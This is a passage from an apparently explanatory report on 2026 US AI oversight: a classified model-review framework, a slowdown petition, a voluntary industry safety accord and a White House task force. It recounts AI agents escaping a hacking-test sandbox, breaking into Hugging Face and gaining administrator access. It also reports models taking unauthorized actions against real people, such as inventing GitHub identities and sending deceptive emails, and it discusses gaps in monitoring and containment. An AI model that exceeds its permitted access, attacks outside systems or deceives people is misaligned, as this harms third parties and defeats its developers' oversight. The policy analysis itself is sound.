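The tests measure how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, as Stanciuc explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The June order classified the tests and the passing threshold, but not the framework, which sets out which models qualify, how a company hands one over, and how the government must protect it. The White House official acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

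Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August officials went through the text with a larger group at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies attended. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) identified the host as the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal policy on computer security.

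Axios published the fullest account of the framework's contents that day. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. One person told Axios that the government was basically telling companies "you know what I mean".

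Companies that officials have told about the secret threshold can manage with this loose definition, but others have to guess what the threshold is.

During the 30 days of government access, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. At the August meeting, they reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Companies still did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether a foreign government could be one.

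#### Open models

Open models are exempt, and the text states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, separately reported the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exemption covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American review was unlikely to reach those companies.

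The exemption has more effect on American developers of open models. They avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Most had not seen the text, which is why Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy itself favors the large companies.

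### Attempts to get it published

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI to banking, where outside auditors and customers need to know what counts as a violation. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, and in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked it to release the text.

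The White House has not publicly explained the secrecy. An obvious reason would be that a published test helps spies and criminals, or lets a developer train its model to score just under the threshold. That is a good argument for classifying the tests and the threshold, as the order does, but a much weaker one for withholding procedures such as how a company applies, who decides and how officials pick the first users.

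The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed requests for those parts on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) also asks about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, and about the legal authority for both programs. The complaint argues that the usual pace of such requests is too slow, because companies release new models every few weeks and the government may apply the secret rules each time.

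The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, handing over 132 pages in mid-September, but almost all of them were blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they showed little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were taking part in the discussions. Despite an agreement the two sides reached that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic facts the public did not know, including which models the framework covers.

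### How a review works in practice

The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which by early October had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). Curi's sources did not name the models. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, but the framework was not yet complete then.

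The department's testing center, which examined GPT-5.6 in the summer, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff were informally answering to a White House office. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, before the June order. It is therefore hard to tell which tests count as reviews under the framework and which would have happened without it.

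The center used to publish some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. While the pause lasts, outsiders cannot see a review's rules or results.

#### The review of GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented review since August is of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-5.6. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

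Astra's release on 3 September followed much the same order as the June procedure. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It had also chosen to slow the release to add safety tests after it realized how capable the model might be. No public evidence shows that officials asked for a delay or changes, so the staged release may have been mostly OpenAI's own choice.

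Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called the review a "productive process". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was interviewing him at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Lutnick had forced a competitor's models offline less than three months earlier, so Altman's praise is not strong evidence that companies like the process.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

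Critics with quite different politics describe the review as de facto licensing. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system and that the blocks on Anthropic and OpenAI had proved it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The liberal Center for American Progress made the longest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It granted that no single step amounts to licensing but argued that together they do, because the government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects when the public gets the model.

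The White House had already replied in July that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing and that companies decide when to release their models.

That is legally correct, since no published rule requires a company to submit a model. But if a company skips the review, the order's wording doesn't protect it from other powers, such as the export controls Lutnick used against Anthropic.

Whether companies are free to refuse in practice depends on what they think would happen if they did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without the agencies' approval. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Protect Democracy, gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Two leading AI companies were also reportedly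 preparing to go public, and would have strong reason to avoid having their main products offline for weeks.

If the account of the call is accurate, the government treated GPT-5.6 much like a model that needed a license, although OpenAI could still have ignored the warning. No company is publicly known to have refused a review and released its model anyway, so nobody outside the government can say whether there would be a penalty or what it would be.

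The June block followed a report about a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused to let the government test the model. The Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". That may describe the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it does not fit what is known of the June block.

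The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted at the time that the government blocked Anthropic's models before the order's testing process could have existed, which also complicates the critics' argument. The same is true of the restrictions on GPT-5.6. Because officials had no settled procedure in either case, neither shows how they behave now that they have one. A framework could even make sudden blocks less likely, for example if it included a promise not to place new restrictions on a model that has passed review unless new evidence appears. If the text contains such a promise, the White House could answer much of the criticism by publishing it.

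Secrecy is the critics' best-supported complaint. A real license normally comes with written criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Companies under the framework have a 30-day limit but, as far as anyone outside knows, none of the other protections. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public would currently have no way to find out.

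Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics published *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) on the day Trump signed the order. Stout approved of the decision to reject licensing but warned that classified tests and federal determinations could still turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies. The evidence roughly supports his warning. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 in June and July, but the public evidence is too thin to say the same of Astra and the Google model.

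Some critics still want the government to have a role. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asked Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### A review applied to the Hugging Face incident

The government finished the framework about three weeks after Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents, so it could not have affected the incident. If the framework had been in force since the spring, OpenAI could have submitted the internal research model under the June order. The model would probably have met the leaked definition, since it was closed-source and among the most capable of its time.

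OpenAI would have had little reason to do so, because it never planned to release this model. The advice to submit models close to launch makes sense for checking a product, since an early version may change a great deal. But it also discourages companies from using the one provision through which the government could have learned of an internal model.

If OpenAI had submitted the model anyway, the testers would have measured its hacking ability, which OpenAI was already measuring with its own test, ExploitGym. A high score would have made the model a covered frontier model, giving officials early access to it and a say in which outside partners used it first, though this model had no outside partners. The score would not have required OpenAI to disconnect its package server from the internet or turn on its monitors.

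Testing how the model behaves, as well as what it can do, might have revealed more. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests in July, Nolan reported. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Government testers can therefore discover that a model attacks outsiders, but the institute did so by giving the models internet access and turning off key safeguards. An American review of this kind would need its own reliable sandbox to protect outsiders.

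Protect Democracy points out that nobody outside the process knows whether the American tests check for such behavior. Even if they do, a test of a single agent could easily have missed what happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents worked together.

#### The limits on employees' access

The leaked limits on employees' access might have had a more direct effect. If they apply to a developer's own staff, as Nolan suggested, OpenAI would have had to restrict use of the internal research model for up to 30 days, and a hacking test planned for those weeks might not have taken place.

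The limits are more likely meant mainly for people on the government's side. The order called for protections against leaks and insider threats while officials have access to a company's model, and storage rules and access logs serve that purpose. The logs would also not provide the information OpenAI needed in an incident like this one, because they show which people have used a model, not which systems the model is using.

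#### Incident reports and test environments

The final text has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios. Axios called this a significant gap that the Hugging Face breach had exposed. The framework may include a confidential process, since Axios' sources described only the lack of a public one. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

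Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wanted mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. All three would have applied to OpenAI's internal research model even if no one had judged it close to release.

The leaked accounts also do not cover how companies build their own test environments. Meta, which was invited to the White House meeting, disclosed that same week that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. The contractor Irregular had accidentally left the test connected to the internet, as it had in Anthropic's case.

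GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face incident, had been through government testing, but OpenAI did not need anyone's approval to run copies of it with fewer safeguards.

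## Calls to slow down, Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord, September 2026

On 28 July, the day before Trump said he was looking at controls, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked his government to help make a slowdown possible. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies, according to the blogger thezvi, who reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

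The signers asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in case the world needs them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their main worry was that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, after which models could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Semafor wrote that industry leaders were joining "calls for a pause", which goes further than the petition.

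Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem that the signers hoped a government could solve. Suppose two laboratories are competing. If one slows down, the other can win the market by racing, and if one races, the other falls behind by slowing down. Each therefore races either way, even if both would prefer to slow down together. A promise does not change this, because each gains by quietly breaking it. The laboratories would need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating, and American law alone could not provide either with Chinese competitors in the race.

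Sam Altman told reporters on 29 July, the day of Trump's remark, that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. So Trump's staff had heard the request by the time he spoke of controls. But the reporter had asked Trump about the break-in, and his answer did not refer to the petition.

The lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety did not want to wait for Washington. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. That would be faster than an international agreement but legally riskier, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

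### What Hassabis, Amodei and Altman wanted

The heads of three leading laboratories all wanted more restraint in 2026, but they proposed different things.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with inspection. He had proposed a standards body that would assess models for safety and that companies would eventually have to join. AI executives had put a related idea to the heads of government of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, according to *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the think tank Brookings. Governments and companies would share some oversight duties through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings recommended accepting the proposal, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

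Amodei was concerned about the speed of AI development. Earlier in 2026 he had thought a slowdown hopeless, because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could enforce a deal with them. In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If politics could not speed up enough, the remaining option was to slow the technology down, and on 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay calling for this.

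Amodei gave two main reasons, according to the Associated Press report *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026). One was that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

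The incident gives Amodei's concern some support. Hundreds of agents worked together in July and gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face within 13 hours. But Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents two days after the intrusion began, helped by the fact that most had already stopped. The internet is also made up of many thousands of networks that different organizations run with different software, so taking over all of it would be far harder than breaking into one company. Amodei was talking about the period from March to September 2027, and he called this a worry, not a prediction.

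Altman backed him that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. This suggests he thought American companies could manage domestic coordination themselves. Elon Musk also called for letting safety measures catch up, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

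Hassabis's idea is the most relevant of the three to the July break-in, provided that the inspectors could examine a company's internal tests. A slower pace might have delayed the internal research model by some months, but it would not have disconnected OpenAI's package server from the internet. Staff under less pressure might, however, have been more willing to stop a test.

### Whether the calls served the companies

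Boak reported that Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that he compared their requests to a Trojan horse. David Sacks, who was still advising Trump on AI, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon also worried that new rules or a slowdown would leave the leading companies with less competition, according to Curi.

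The suspicion has good economic grounds. A company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department, while a startup may not be able to, so a rule that costs every company the same hurts small ones most. If the leading companies all slow down together, they keep their lead. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. On 30 September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. The prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

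Altman replied that pacing has drawbacks but is "well worth" them. Stocks slipped on 14 September, the Monday after Amodei's essay, because investors expected a slower buildout to reduce demand for chips and construction materials. The companies that would lose those sales are mostly suppliers, so the drop is little evidence of whether a slowdown would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI more than their smaller rivals. The prospectus is weak evidence for either side, since lawyers list even remote risks in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits.

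OpenAI's earlier conduct is a bigger problem for the companies' case. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman may have changed his mind since then, but if executives ignored their own staff in the spring, outsiders have reason to want more than a promise.

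Whether regulation protects large companies depends on how lawmakers write it. A license that every developer needed would fit Vance's description fairly well, but the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside audits, does not, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. The companies' motives also do not determine whether the danger is real. Hugging Face had no interest in making OpenAI's models look powerful, and it discovered the break-in before it knew whose models were responsible.

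### Trump's post of 14 September

Trump replied to the executives on social media that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said the United States already had one. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it. In a second post he warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and attributed the concerns to the size of the American lead.

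Seven weeks earlier, Trump had told a reporter, "We're looking at controls." He raised the same concern about China both times. In July he was at least willing to consider controls, though that concern limited how far he would go, and he said that "we have to be careful in both ways". In September he used it to reject new controls altogether, and treated people who asked for them as China's helpers.

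The two statements are easier to reconcile if "controls" never meant general rules. As evidence that he was a sufficient guardrail himself, Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He presumably meant the Pentagon dispute or the June block on Anthropic's models, in both of which officials made a decision about a single company. On this reading, Trump accepted government restraints on AI companies as long as he and his officials could decide when to impose them, but rejected a standing law that would bind his administration as well as the companies.

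A president's judgment would not have prevented the July break-in, because he can act only on what he knows. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended, and no duty or procedure would have brought the White House the warnings of May and June. A safeguard that depends on the president's judgment also changes with each election.

Trump was under growing political pressure over AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were due on 3 November, and many voters also opposed new data centers near their homes. This pressure may explain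 why Trump gathered AI executives to sign a voluntary safety pact two weeks after he had dismissed guardrails.

### A channel with China for AI incidents

In the week before that meeting, Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic about going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September, as quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

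If an AI agent broke into Chinese computers from American servers, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Such a channel would let Washington explain quickly, which could prevent retaliation. Governments have long kept hotlines for military accidents for the same reason. But the channel does not limit what either country builds, so it is much less than the international effort that the petition's signers wanted.

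The July incident also shows how such a channel could fail. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company on 11 July, Beijing could have asked Washington whose they were. Washington would not have known, and OpenAI would not have known for another nine days. The channel would work much better if both countries required their laboratories to report an escape promptly, because officials could then recognize when an incident had started in one of their own country's laboratories.

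Even so, the agreement weakens one argument against regulation. Trump and Vance treated AI as a contest in which any restraint helps China, and Trump said again on 29 September that there would be no "second place". But China's government had just agreed to at least one joint precaution. This falls far short of agreeing to slow down, but it was more than Amodei had expected of authoritarian countries at the start of the year.

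### OpenAI's halted model

On Monday 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He wanted OpenAI to be able to make "very confident safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Basu, he also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

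OpenAI held back a model without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is some evidence against the strict form of the prisoner's dilemma. However, it is difficult to measure how much OpenAI gave up. On the day of Altman's interview, the company presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant designed to act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

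Halting a rollout keeps a model away from the public, but OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model. OpenAI could have prevented that model's part in the attack by not training it, or by waiting until the sandbox was secure to test it with its safeguards off. The pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August was therefore more relevant to the July incident than the halted rollout was.

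### The text of the September accord

Trump had lunch with the executives at the White House on 29 September and published their agreement that evening on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The agreement concerns today's AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology, and he ordered federal agencies the same day to use it.

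Trump signed the accord, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's product event that day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The companies promised what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits":

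1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
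3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether those controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards as models improve.

The words about hacking are the clearest trace of the summer's events in any document Trump signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected them to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. One strength of the wording is that it covers whatever a company's models do, including unreleased ones, whereas the June order deals with models on their way to release. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety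 Accord* (2026), the promise makes no exception for tests, while the Kill Switch Act, the House bill on shutdown orders, does. It would also apply in a sandbox that a contractor had set up badly, because the developer has to control the model wherever it runs. The phrase "in unintended ways" still allows legitimate hacking tests.

The standard for the audits is much weaker. The outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In its handling of the July incident, for example, OpenAI set the scope for the outside reviewers it invited, and that scope excluded whether its remedies would work. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having an assessor licensed by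 the Commerce Department judge whether the largest companies' controls are good enough.

The text sets no deadline or penalty, and the reports go to the company's own board. It says the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it does not require a company to publish an audit or tell outsiders about an incident.

#### The sentence about later laws

The signers agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and added that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. This wording doesn't commit any signer to support a bill, but by signing, Trump accepted that binding rules might one day be reasonable. Fifteen days earlier he had written that a strong president was the only control AI needed, and on the morning of the signing he had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the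 technology.

People who signed or praised the accord disagreed about what came next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Congress could have started from the FRONTIER Act, which already contained legal versions of the outside audit and of a company plan for managing risks.

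### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, the accord cannot be enforced in court, at least on its own terms, and Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said he was considering a board of about 10 people to watch over the companies.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the lunch, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. But Gold and Talcott (2026) found in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the pact left open how it would be enforced. Kinnard reported that Trump pointed to existing law and said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation "automatically". But the law on computer intrusion is aimed at deliberate hackers, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face.

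Experts disagreed about whether voluntary steps were enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the damage from hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation because, in his view, the American people bear the consequences of the risks that frontier developers take.

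The voluntary accord has a precedent in 2023, when seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at Joe Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to test the security of their systems rigorously, both internally and with outsiders. OpenAI kept its promise to test, but that did not make the testing safe. Three years later its models attacked Hugging Face during an internal security test.

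### Securities law as a means of enforcement

Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force, disagreed with the critics. Curi reported that he and other officials believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight.

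Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, when the speaker knows or recklessly ignores the truth. If a company told investors that its models could not get out of its test systems while its directors had an auditor's report explaining that they could, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, could sue, as could shareholders who lost money. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors who consciously ignored such warnings.

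Kupor is therefore right that the accord could have legal effects that its text does not mention. In June, OpenAI's managers had not grasped what its technical staff had found. Once the board has received such a finding in writing from an auditor, the company can no longer easily plead ignorance.

But securities law requires companies to be truthful with investors, and a company with a badly built sandbox doesn't break it if it has said nothing misleading about the sandbox. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence violates Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Anthropic's prospectus warned frankly of risks to all of humanity, so an investor would have trouble arguing that the company had concealed the danger in general, although a false statement about a particular safeguard could still be fraud.

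The size of the harm matters too. Investors in a company worth more than a trillion dollars might not care much about a break-in in which another firm lost some credentials and a few weeks of work. But the break-in at Hugging Face attracted enormous attention, so a court might well have considered it important. A court could easily find a quieter incident, such as the escapes in May, unimportant. Hugging Face would have had no claim as a victim, because these laws compensate people who bought or sold the company's shares.

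Kupor's argument also applies better to some signers than to others. Google, Meta and Nvidia have long been publicly traded, so they report regularly to investors and have many shareholders ready to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in July. The ban on fraud also covers private share sales, as the SEC's case against the blood-testing company Theranos showed. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully have lied to the investors from whom it was seeking $30 billion, but a private company publishes far less information that outsiders can check. By late September Anthropic was preparing to go public, while OpenAI, whose models caused the most serious incident, had postponed its listing.

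The SEC must also be willing to act. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, over what the company had told investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 but let one about a public security statement proceed. The SEC, by then led by Trump appointees, dropped the case in November 2025. Shareholders can sue without the agency, but usually do so after the harm is public and the share price has fallen.

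Liability may even make audits worse. If a frank report can later serve as evidence against the company, its lawyers have a reason to keep the audit narrow, and the accord lets the company set the audit's scope. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting the scope itself.

Another federal law, the ban on deceptive business practices, would fit the accord somewhat better. In 2023 Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, could use the paperwork from that year's commitments in its oversight. The FTC can act against private companies, and a public promise that a company knowingly breaks may be deceptive. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and it would act only after the company had broken it.

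Together these laws do some good by making false claims of safety risky. They do not amount to oversight of laboratories, because no official would inspect a test environment or have the power to stop a test.

### The accord applied to OpenAI in July

If the accord had been in force since the spring and OpenAI had kept to it, the company would have changed its controls on hacking first. It was not running its monitors on ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking, and without them it would have found it hard to keep a promise to ensure that models do not hack outside systems.

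The internal team might have mattered more. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the staff on call advised letting the test continue. A separate team with a duty to get problems fixed could have overruled them. But the accord does not say that this team may halt a test, and the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after the incident is more specific.

An outside auditor could have noticed the faulty sandboxes, but only by visiting at the right time. The same is true of the assessors in the FRONTIER Act. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring worked "as intended" could also have approved the monitoring, because OpenAI had never intended it to cover ExploitGym.

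OpenAI already had a committee similar to the board committee in the accord. It set up a safety and security committee in 2024, which soon became an independent body of the board with the authority to delay a model's release. Under the accord, the staff who run the controls would have sent reports directly to such a committee. If executives did dismiss internal warnings, as the New York Times reported, letting staff bypass them might have been the most valuable part of the accord. The directors would still have had to understand the warning and act on it within two weeks.

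NPR reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI had gone beyond parts of the accord by the end of August, so its signature mostly confirmed changes it had already made. The accord also would not have helped Hugging Face learn whose agents had broken in, because OpenAI's staff would have reported to their own directors and Hugging Face would still have had to wait for OpenAI to contact it.

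## The White House task force and the question of new rules, October to December 2026

On 4 October, five days after signing the September accord, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was creating a "Super Intelligence Force" to work out what the government itself should do about AI. He wrote that it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

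Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks as members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

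The appointment effectively made Clayton the administration's AI czar, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and may therefore be sympathetic to Kupor's view that securities law gives the September accord some force. He told the Journal that the task force would assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). He said this almost two weeks before the group's first official meeting.

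The task force has no budget and no legal authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot write a rule, demand a document or fine a company. But its members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director sets the secret threshold for the government's model reviews. Michael's department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Ferguson's agency can take companies to court. Ruberry's list does not include Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who forced Anthropic's models offline in June, the harshest use of government power over AI that year.

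### When the advice is due

Trump gave the group 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027, nearly six weeks after a new Congress takes office. Counted from Trump's announcement, it would have been due on 1 February.

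At the October meeting the task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The last is the most relevant to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI lost control of its own agents. A study of cybersecurity alone could easily concentrate on outside attackers and ignore how laboratories contain their own models.

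Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan (2026) cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### The two camps

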